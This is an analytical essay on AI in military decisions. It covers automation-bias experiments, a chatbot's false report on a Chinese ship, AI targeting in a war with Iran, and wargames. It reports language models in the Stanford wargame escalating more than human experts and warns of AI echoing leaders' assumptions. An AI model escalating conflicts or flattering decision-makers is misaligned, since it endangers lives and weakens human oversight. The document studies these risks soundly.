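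P(guilty | flagged) = (0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.009

The tool has a 90% chance of flagging a guilty ship. The chance that a flagged ship is guilty is far lower, because innocent ships are so common that the 1% wrongly flagged greatly outnumber all the guilty ones. For even half of its flags to be right, the tool could wrongly flag only about 1 innocent ship in 11,000.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of ships carrying components. Special Operations Command Pacific already had intelligence about this ship's manifest, so it may not have been an ordinary vessel. If 1 in 100 ships that attract such attention carried components, a flag from the same tool would be right about 48% of the time. An analyst therefore needs to know why the ship attracted attention.

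A second check can help greatly if it is independent. If the starting figure is again 1 in 10,000, and a second source with the same error rates but unrelated causes of error also flags the ship, the chance of guilt rises from 0.9% to about 45%. But asking AI to rewrite the first finding as a formal report adds no evidence, so the chance stays at 0.9% even though the document looks more convincing.

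The example simplifies the real case. Nobody has published error rates for the chatbot, and the analyst asked about one ship, not a million. But if thousands of analysts ask chatbots about thousands of ships, the military is in effect screening them all, and the alarming answers are most likely to reach a commander.

An alarm can be worth checking even when it is probably false. A 1% chance that a ship is carrying parts for a nuclear weapon could easily justify another satellite image or a call to the port where the ship loaded. It is a much weaker reason for an armed boarding, especially when such a check could first raise that 1% or bring it close to zero.

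### The push to use AI everywhere

The analyst worked in a military whose leaders wanted to adopt more AI quickly. In January 2026, a few weeks before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI Acceleration Strategy that aims to make the armed forces "AI-first". It covers decision support from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to striking it and judging the result. According to a memo announcing the strategy, three million civilian and military personnel will get access to leading AI models, at all levels of classification. In a speech, Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers".

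Some bureaucratic barriers should be removed, but others are useful checks, such as requiring a second analyst to approve a report. The Pentagon already has principles that would have helped in the case of the ship. They require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and personnel to use appropriate judgement. If the finding had been traceable, readers would have been able to see that it came from a chatbot. In practice, CNN's sources said, parts of the government use different tools and safety procedures, and there is no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

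Ornedo's headline attributes the near miss to Hegseth's strategy. The timing fits, and the strategy did encourage the kind of AI use that went wrong. But people in many jobs use chatbots without being told to, so the strategy may not be why this analyst used one.

### Maven and the pace of the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, which US forces used to help choose targets in Iran, is much older than the strategy. The journalist Katrina Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that it started with computer vision, software that identifies objects in images. Drew Cukor, the colonel who ran the project, wanted something to demonstrate the future of war.

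By 2026 Maven included a language model. Computer vision can mark a vehicle in a photograph, but only the language model can search intelligence reports to find out who owns it. The model speeds up the parts of the kill chain that consist of reading, sorting and writing. It doesn't shorten a missile's flight time, and an officer can't use it to learn what is inside a building today if every record of the building is ten years old.

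Press reports said the military used Anthropic's Claude in the war. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and turned to OpenAI after the company refused to remove guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Trump declared that the government would stop using Anthropic's tools. Within hours, US forces used them in an attack on Iran, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026).

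The software's contribution to the war's pace is hard to measure. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, wrote that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours and enabled the United States to hit more than 1,000 targets in that time. If it generated only hundreds, some of the targets probably came from elsewhere, such as plans officers drew up before the war. The Pentagon's total of 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's number, which is also consistent with the military having prepared targets in advance.

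Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that US forces attacked more than 3,000 targets using intelligence gathered by Claude. Claude's role could have been anything from proposing a target to summarising a document in the target's file.

Faster software can still weaken the human check on targets. Suppose ten officers each work eight hours a day and spend two hours on every proposed target. Together they can check 40 targets a day. If software starts to propose 400 a day and nobody hires more officers, they have only 12 minutes for each target. A person still checks every target, but much less thoroughly. These numbers are invented too, but the problem is general.

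### The school in Minab

Early in the war, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people. Critics quickly suspected AI, but former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026).

The public knows the inquiry's preliminary findings only from sources who described them to CNN. According to these sources, US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information that did not show the site now held a school. The inquiries then turned to whether a person had verified the target, and Air Force Times reported that they had not yet received an official explanation.

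The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying one of the targets as a school. Both this and the account of outdated data could be true if the note was in one file and the coordinates came from another. In that case, the military had the right information but failed to connect it with the target. A language model that searches across files might have found the note, so AI could in principle have prevented the strike as well as hastened it.

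Outdated records can cause deadly mistakes without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply office, and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved there. That campaign was far slower than the one in Iran, but reviewers still missed the error.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who oversaw Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the work. A shortage of trained staff weakens human checks, especially when software sends those staff more targets.

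An explanation of the Minab strike that blames only AI or only humans is incomplete. Old data alone could have caused the strike. Speed contributed only if someone would have found the school with more time, and the findings so far do not show whether anyone would have.

### Whether speed changed leaders' choices

The war with Iran provides good evidence that AI helps forces strike more targets, but little evidence that it makes leaders choose a more violent course.

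The best argument that speed affects leaders' choices is that it gives them more options. If software lets a small staff do far more targeting work, a president can order a campaign that the staff could not otherwise have supported, and can keep it going for weeks. Commanders may also feel that delay has become more dangerous because the enemy has similar tools. An admiral who thinks Iran can now find a ship faster, for example, has a reason to strike earlier. Schuler recounts that Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked actor who had used Claude to track American naval forces and to look for weaknesses in ships' communications equipment.

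But having more options does not explain why a leader chose one of them. The United States fought large air wars long before Maven, and no public evidence shows that Trump attacked Iran because software had made targets easier to find. The dispute with Anthropic is weak evidence that he did not, since a president who thought the war depended on the company's model would have been unlikely to ban it hours before the first strikes. Trump may not have known how much the forces relied on the model, though, or may have expected them to keep using it for a while.

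The Chinese ship incident is better evidence, because a chatbot's false finding led commanders to prepare an operation they would otherwise have had no apparent reason to consider. It mainly supports the claim that machine advice can mislead people. Speed may also have made things worse. One of CNN's sources thought so, saying "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster". To test that, an investigator would need to know how many hours passed between the chatbot's answer and the first take-off, who read the report in that time, and whether anyone asked for a delay. CNN's sources have not supplied that timeline.

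Officials defend the rapid adoption of AI by arguing that the United States must not fall behind in case it one day has to fight China. Worry about a rival's AI can therefore raise the risk of escalation before any crisis begins, if it leads a government to give its analysts chatbots before agreeing on how to check the answers.

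## Experiments on how people use machine advice

The Chinese ship incident can't show how often people follow bad advice from a machine, but experiments can measure it. A participant makes a judgement, receives advice from a machine or a person, and then keeps or changes the answer. The experimenter knows the right answer and controls whether the advice is right, so there are four possible results:

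| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | Correct use | Automation bias |
| Person rejects it | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

A person who can't see an object clearly may sensibly defer to a tool that is usually right, so one switch to a wrong answer doesn't prove bias. Switches like this measure bias best when participants could have checked the advice themselves.

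Automation bias can cause two types of error. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on wrong output, such as by raising an alert because software reports that enemy launchers have left their base when they haven't. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, explains that a reviewer may treat the lack of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong, even when the system couldn't have detected the problem. Officers might conclude that the launchers are still at their base because the software has flagged nothing. Experiments that count how often participants switch to the machine's answer detect only errors of commission, because participants must receive advice before they can follow it.

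### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative, except that those in Russia and China included only city dwellers.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using a guide to the shapes of wings and tails. After five practice rounds with immediate feedback, they did ten real rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft obscured. In the harder rounds, one of the identifying features was completely hidden.

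After most answers, a supposed team member recommended an identification. The researchers randomly varied three things about this advice:

- It came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- The adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it.
- The recommendation was right or wrong.

In the remaining rounds no advice arrived and the first answer stood.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. They followed human advisers more often than AI ones when the advisers had extensive testing and training, but followed the AI more often when the advisers were still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to a partly trained analyst.

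The main finding is that people with some knowledge of AI switched their answers after AI advice more often than those with the least or the most. Horowitz and Kahn combined quiz answers, familiarity and practical experience into one index. They estimated that the switching rate was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% as AI background rose, and fell to 16% at the top. They see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and those who know most can tell when to check it.

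The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it includes switches to right answers as well as wrong ones. The fall from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people rejected more bad advice, more good advice, or both. A separate analysis offers a little more support. Among people who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. One would expect about 50% from people who couldn't tell good advice from bad, so knowledge seems to have helped this group. But few people scored near the top of the index. Three quarters scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly.

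Most participants were also poor at identifying aircraft. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, and random guessing would have averaged 2.5, so many had good reason to take advice. People who got every practice round wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

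| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Practice answers that were correct | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds with advice in which people switched | 23% | 14% |
| Switches to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Reported algorithm aversion | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets are the most useful figures for automation bias, because they cover only rounds in which the AI was wrong and participants could have checked its advice. The 95% confidence intervals are 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. The overall switching rates are less certain. They are 11.6% and 6.5% in the paper's text but 23% and 14% in its tables, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In both sets of figures,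 the cadets switched little more than half as often as the public.

The figures for algorithm aversion are probably much too high. About half of the AI's recommendations were right, so aversion in 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The researchers say they counted only advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but their totals are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. Many of the supposed refusals may therefore come from people whose first answer was already right. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

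The cadets clearly followed bad advice less often than the public did, but the reason is uncertain. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think military education and training with AI may have helped, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, so they needed advice less often. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took the survey later, in 2025 rather than 2022, after chatbots had become common. The researchers think this matters little because the aircraft task had not changed, but the cadets had had three more years to see AI make mistakes.

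In the same analysis, a person's AI background did not predict automation bias. This is some evidence against the idea that knowledge protects people, but the analysis looked for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curve that rises and then falls.

By the paper's lower set of rates, cadets switched 8.5% of the time after advice from a source labelled well tested and 4.6% of the time after advice from one labelled as still in training. Whether the source was human or AI made almost no difference. The researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the label was unrelated to accuracy in this experiment. They interpret the cadets' response to it as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it would be sensible outside the laboratory, where testing is usually a guide to quality. But a commander with the same habit could be misled by a test report that was out of date or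 covered the wrong conditions.

### How better accuracy can make people less careful

Automation bias may not fade as machines improve. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that reported more automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A likely explanation is that people check a system less often after many checks have found no errors.

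In a hypothetical example, one tool makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 reports. Its users know it is unreliable and catch 90% of them, so five get through. A better tool makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000 reports, but its users trust it and catch only 20%, so eight get through. With different numbers, fewer mistakes could get through with the better tool, but its users would still be more likely to miss any given mistake it makes.

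Officers who check a more accurate tool less often are being partly rational, since they have other work to do. It becomes a bias when they check it less than its accuracy justifies. This is more likely in a crisis, because officers can come to trust a tool in peacetime and then use it in situations unlike any it was tested on. Its accuracy may drop when they have the least time to notice.

### The USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

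On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* presents this as algorithm aversion. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the result.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that account. Members of the crew did get correct machine data wrong. They reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, while the ship's recorded data showed it climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But Aegis had not labelled the aircraft an airliner, so the crew were not overruling the system's judgement. An operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport the airliner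 had just left. This helped convince the crew that they faced an F-14 fighter, and the investigators thought the crew had then unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat. The case is better described as misreading data under stress than as distrust of a machine.

The Patriot shootings of 2003 are closer to automation bias. On 23 March, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the systems that track aircraft and distinguish friendly ones from enemy ones, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to automated settings.

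Britain's Ministry of Defence investigated the loss of the Tornado and found that the way the aircraft was flying had led the Patriot system to classify it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them too little practice in spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also concluded that operators had learned to trust the software.

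If an army teaches its crews to trust a system too much, the army is mainly at fault. *What is Human in Judgment?* also distinguishes the army's fault from the crews', but its experiment could not have detected overtrust taught by an army because participants had no standing orders about when to believe the AI.

The Vincennes crew might have spared the airliner if they had trusted the ship's data more, and the Patriot crew might have spared the Tornado if they had trusted the system's classification less. Telling all crews to trust machines more, or less, would have helped in one case and done harm in the other. Relying on one's own expectations is no safer as a general rule. Petrov relied on his when he rejected a false alarm in 1983, but the Vincennes crew misread correct data because of what they expected to see.

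### From identifying aircraft to running a crisis

Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification partly because relatively junior personnel do it. Their experiment is therefore a reasonable, if simplified, test of how a Patriot operator would use machine advice, but a much poorer test of how a head of government would. Participants chose between two possible answers and had a guide to the right one. A president may have to judge whether a rival is preparing to attack, with no such guide and possibly before the rival has decided. A president also has advisers, more at stake and sometimes more time.

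Participants in the experiments also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Analysts often start from the machine's output instead, and Stein warns that this habit gradually changes how people review evidence, in ways they find hard to notice. The experiments may therefore underestimate automation bias among staff who start from an AI's draft.

These experiments also miss the effect of a machine agreeing with the person. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI may hand leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". Suppose a president already suspects that an attack is coming and an AI adviser agrees. The president becomes more certain and stops asking questions, but an experiment that counted only changed answers would record no effect.

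The European Leadership Network (2026) came closer to real conditions by simulating a nuclear crisis with ambiguous information and AI-assisted inputs. The participants, who included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers, then discussed how group dynamics and machine outputs had affected their judgement. Researchers can use such discussions to decide what to test, but not to calculate an error rate.

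In October 2023, Lushenko (2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*) surveyed experienced officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are closer to national decisions than cadets are. Most were between 36 and 55 years old. They read descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war and rated their trust in it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technology, such as its precision and the number of civilians it killed, to see which ones affected their trust.

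On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 when the technology put the most civilians at risk. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Adoption of the technology by China or Russia made no clear difference. However, some officers said that use by an adversary made them less confident, and one worried that China might have developed countermeasures.

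These results are evidence against the idea that officers accept any advice a machine gives, but the survey measured what officers say they would trust, not what they do with wrong advice. Lushenko acknowledges that it did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. The scenario is also set in a war that has already begun, so it provides only indirect evidence about a decision to start one. The officers' preference for precise systems does not protect them from the accuracy paradox, because people are most likely to stop checking those systems.

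### When accurate information is not enough

In all these experiments, the problem is wrong or neglected information. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that leaders can also misjudge accurate information. One reason is *psychic numbing*, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims. Another is that an immediate goal, such as saving troops, can crowd out concern about distant consequences, such as famine after a nuclear war.

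In one experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults considered a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. The alternative was a nuclear strike on a large city, which would end the war faster with no further deaths among American troops. Some participants read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and 31.6% of them preferred it to continuing the ground war. Others read that it would kill 2 million, twenty times as many, and 27.6% preferred it, only four percentage points fewer.

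Participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1%, but the share who supported one of the two strikes rose to 40%, and most of them chose the smaller one. The comparison made people notice the extra deaths but also made killing 100,000 people look moderate.

Slovic and Lin argue that AI will add to these weaknesses by delivering warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can absorb them. In their hypothetical example, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, but a worried official doesn't know what the movement means and reads it as a possible sign of preparation.

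Their evidence for psychic numbing is much stronger than their evidence about AI. The Iran experiment involved no AI and no overload, and its participants were members of the public with no responsibility for the result. The aircraft experiments didn't vary the amount of information either. The nearest comparison comes from the harder rounds, which gave people less time and hid more of the aircraft. Switching rose by three to four percentage points in those rounds, but it is sensible to rely more on advice when one can see less. None of this research tested whether a flood of AI reports makes leaders more likely to escalate.

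The Iran experiment raises a concern about decision-support systems that draw up military options. Adding a very destructive option to a list could make a less destructive one more attractive, even if every casualty estimate is accurate and nobody chooses the most destructive option.

### What training and design can change

The West Point results make training look promising, but they don't show which part of a cadet's education helped, or whether any of it did. A better test would randomly assign half of a group of officers to a course on AI errors and measure everyone's decisions afterwards. It should also count refusals of good advice, because a course that only made people suspicious would reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion. The cadets had less automation bias than the public but about the same reported aversion, so reducing one may not reduce the other.

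On system design, *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective measures encourage people to think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding may increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A paragraph explaining why software has flagged a ship as carrying nuclear components may therefore be less useful than a link to the cargo manifest.

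How a system presents its answers may also matter. The Atlantic Council's *AI agents promise a life free from friction* (2026) warns that fluent answers that don't mention uncertainty can create a false sense of certainty. Showing a confidence figure is a reasonable remedy, but officers would need to know what it means, and a badly estimated 95% could mislead them more than no figure at all.

After the Vincennes disaster, the Pentagon's review recommended looking at ways to show on the ship's large displays whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The crew had been working that out from changing altitude figures during the battle. After the Patriot shootings, the Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement, which would require changes to software, displays and training. These proposals address errors that people made, but neither inquiry tested whether the changes would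 have prevented them.

A simple measure would be to have analysts record their own judgement before they see the machine's, as participants in the aircraft experiments did. This would preserve an independent opinion and let a commander see when software had changed an analyst's mind. It works only if analysts have the original evidence and enough time to examine it, and a Patriot crew with one minute did not have enough time.

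## Wargames in which people command automated weapons

A Patriot crew with one minute to decide has little chance to question its software. The earlier decision about how much the software may do on its own matters more. Wargames let researchers watch people make that decision and deal with its consequences.

### RAND's game of 2020

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a game set in a future in which China dominates its region. The United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and every country has AI and autonomous weapons. The researchers wanted to know whether a conflict would escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions at that speed.

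People and machines shared the decisions, and players could change how much each decided. Some forces had crews and others did not, and players chose different autonomy settings to show resolve. An old idea about bargaining explains why they might do this. Keating (2026), in the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, recounts Michael Horowitz's thought experiment about the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which President Kennedy programs American ships to fire on any Soviet vessel that runs the blockade, with no further order from him. This would have been like throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, so that only the other driver can prevent the crash.

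A government that automates its weapons to show it won't back down needs its rival to see that it has given up control. But the rival can't see a weapon's autonomy setting, and a commander can reverse it at any time. The government may therefore take on the risk of automation without deterring anyone.

Wong's team had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anybody caring, but in RAND's game the fighting escalated until it killed people. "It was a different game after that," Wong recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The machines had escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. RAND calls this inadvertent escalation and attributes it to the speed of the autonomous systems.

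The study also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. For example, a captain may turn a ship away slowly to offer the other side a way out, but a system that tracks only distance and speed would still treat the ship as a target within range. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, warns that leaders may act more aggressively when they risk fewer of their own people, a form of moral hazard.

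RAND called the study exploratory, and one game can't prove much. The same people didn't play a matching game with ordinary forces, so nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from the machines. Uncontrolled variables are the norm in wargaming, according to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks. A single game is more useful for finding a path to war that planners had missed. Wong cites the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that even very intelligent people can't list things that haven't occurred to them.

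### The carrier group and the fishing boats

Rather than rely on a single game, researchers can give the same crisis to many teams and randomly vary its details. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did this at Stanford in *Human vs. Machine*, with 48 teams made up of 214 national security experts with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence and universities. An earlier version of the paper reported results from the first 107 experts, in 21 teams.

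The game takes place in 2026. The United States has promised Taiwan new missiles, China has rehearsed an invasion, and an American aircraft carrier and its escorts are near the Taiwan Strait. Boats from China's maritime militia, a force of fishing vessels that supports the Chinese navy, are manoeuvring dangerously close to the American ships. Some have fired light weapons at an American helicopter without hurting anyone. The American crews are overworked, and their existing defences are too slow for so many possible threats.

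Players act as senior officials who advise the president. They must recommend whether to switch on a new AI system that links the defences of all the ships and picks out targets. The system can wait for a person to approve each shot, or it can fire by itself, which makes it 25–30% more effective. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

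The researchers randomly varied three details, giving eight versions of the game:

| Detail | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI in tests | 70–85% | 95–99% |
| Crew training | Basic, with hands-on practice for only some of the crew | Extensive, including practice under stress |
| China's reaction in the second move | Claims control of the sea and air around Taiwan | Announces exercises but calls for calm and pulls its boats back |

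In the first move, teams could select any of seven orders, which ranged from holding fire in all circumstances to firing on nearby Chinese vessels and included three levels of human control over the new weapon. The second move was set three days later, after a destroyer in the AI-linked network had fired on militia boats and caused heavy Chinese casualties. The dead fishermen had become heroes in China. Teams then chose a response from a list that ran from diplomacy to invasion.

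Every team faced this accident, whatever it had recommended. The experiment therefore shows what people authorise beforehand and how they respond afterwards, but not whether giving a weapon more freedom makes accidents more likely.

Among the first 107 players, China's reaction changed what teams did, but crew training had no detectable effect. The system's accuracy may have had a small effect, but the researchers couldn't distinguish it from chance. That is surprising, because the less accurate version would misjudge 15 to 30 percent of encounters and the more accurate one only 1 to 5 percent. Perhaps players ignored the figures, but with only about ten teams for each level of accuracy, the researchers could have missed any effect that wasn't large.

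Teams that chose aggressive actions in the first move were more likely to choose them in the second. In the full sample, 94% did so, compared with 65% of teams that had started with de-escalatory actions. The researchers counted almost everything in the second move except diplomacy and economic incentives as aggressive, including gathering more intelligence, so the 65% figure doesn't mean that most of the initially cautious teams attacked China. The difference between the two groups could also come from who was on each team, since hawkish people are likely to make hawkish choices in both moves.

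### How language models played the same game

The researchers gave the briefing to three of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and later GPT-4o. One model wrote the whole discussion among six imaginary experts and then chose their actions. The researchers ran 80 games for each set-up.

GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the first 107 experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. But these counts give ordering more intelligence the same weight as opening fire, and some of the differences were serious. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the experts to let the weapon fire by itself, and GPT-4 was more likely to have the machine choose the target and a person fire. Both models were also more likely than the experts to give the order to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not simply more warlike. Lamparth and colleagues judged the models more likely to escalate in the first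 move but found no clear pattern in the second.

The models also differed from each other. GPT-3.5's rate of ordering fire on Chinese vessels was 23 percentage points higher than GPT-4's, and its rate of activating the civilian reserve or the draft was 52 points higher. GPT-4 more often chose to defend or to use cyber operations. A government that took advice from such a system could get a different strategy after a software update, even if the crisis had not changed.

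When the researchers added the president's three priorities to the briefing, the share of games in which GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels rose by 17 percentage points, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 may have given more weight to the first priority, protecting sailors and ships. The simulated experts mostly made short statements and agreed with each other, even when they were instructed to argue. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" made no statistically significant difference to their choices. Longer discussions made the models more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams but tended to make GPT-4o more aggressive than those teams.

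All three models are now old, and these quirks may not appear in newer ones, but the broader concern remains. According to the notes to a September 2026 podcast, *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026), AI models tend to escalate when the stakes are open-ended. Kenneth Payne's nuclear simulations with more recent models raise the same concern.

A game at George Mason University in Virginia had the opposite result. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human team and an AI both advised on a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The humans threatened force, launched offensive cyber operations, imposed wider sanctions and decided to escort merchant ships through the strait, while the AI's recommendations were mostly defensive. One game is weak evidence about people in general, but it does show that machines aren't always the more aggressive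 side, and that the result depends on the model, the instructions and the humans it faces.

### The same crisis seen from Beijing

Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the Stanford experiment, directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme. For several years she has run crisis games about AI in which people play both sides of the conflict. In autumn 2025 Keating played a senior Chinese general in one of these games. The other players were congressional and policy staff in a Washington conference room.

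The script mirrors the American one. Chinese commanders wanted permission to switch on an AI system that coordinates their ships' defences, which had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. Keating's group decided to use it only with a person approving each shot. A few days later the system malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel, killing several Americans. Politicians in Washington called for retaliation, American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that President Trump was close to a formal alliance with the island.

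Every group in the game kept a human in the loop, and none changed that decision as the crisis worsened. This is evidence against the idea that leaders under pressure will readily hand control to machines. It also fits Horowitz's view that few things matter more to militaries in a crisis than control over decisions. But the players were not losing ships as they deliberated, and Americans playing Chinese generals may not choose as Chinese generals would. RAND's players, who could adjust their settings to send a message, were more willing to use autonomy.

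Human control may also make an accident harder to explain. According to The Forge, one way automation leads to escalation is that a machine's error is hard to tell from a deliberate attack. Suppose China announces that a person must approve every shot, and then one of its ships fires. American leaders could reasonably conclude that a person approved it. If China had admitted that the system fired by itself, they might more easily believe it was a malfunction, but they would also have more reason to fear another.

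### The crash of 6 May 2010

In these Taiwan games, people had time to confer after the accident. Some strategists fear a *flash war*, in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other so quickly that a conflict escalates before anyone can intervene. AI Frontiers lists machine speed as one of three ways AI could be making war more likely, and CSIS notes that several accounts predict flash wars. Because nobody has observed one, people who predict them argue by analogy with the stock market, as Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at CNAS, does in his book *Army of None*.

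On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 9%, much of it within minutes, and regained most of the loss in less than an hour. America's two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September. With prices already falling that day, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the contract's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price.

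Its orders then interacted with those of other programs:

1. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts. Their programs avoid holding large amounts for long, so they soon began to sell.
2. They sold largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but together they ended up holding only about 200 more than before.
3. This frantic reselling raised the volume of trading. The original program was following volume, so it sold faster.
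4. As the price dropped, other traders withdrew, and there were fewer buyers for the contracts that were still on sale.

Each of these programs followed a rule that its owner had thought sensible, and those rules interacted to cause the fall without any program having to malfunction.

At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased and buyers had begun to return. The price steadied and then rose. But many individual shares kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes. Afterwards the exchanges cancelled thousands of the worst trades.

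Some traders also try to mislead the programs. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating this market with orders he meant to cancel, though how much he contributed to the crash remains disputed. Military systems would face enemies with much stronger reasons to deceive them.

### The arithmetic of a spiral

A simple model shows when such a spiral grows. Let the first hostile act have an intensity of 1, and let each side answer with *r* times the intensity of the other's last move. After *n* further moves the intensity is:

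intensity = rⁿ

| Further moves | Each answer 1.2 times the last | Each answer 0.8 times the last |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 38.34 | 0.01 |

If each response is 1.2 times as intense as the attack before it, perhaps to make sure the other side understands the message, no single step is dramatic, but ten moves raise the intensity to about six times its starting level. At 0.8, the intensity falls to about a tenth of its starting level after the same number of moves.

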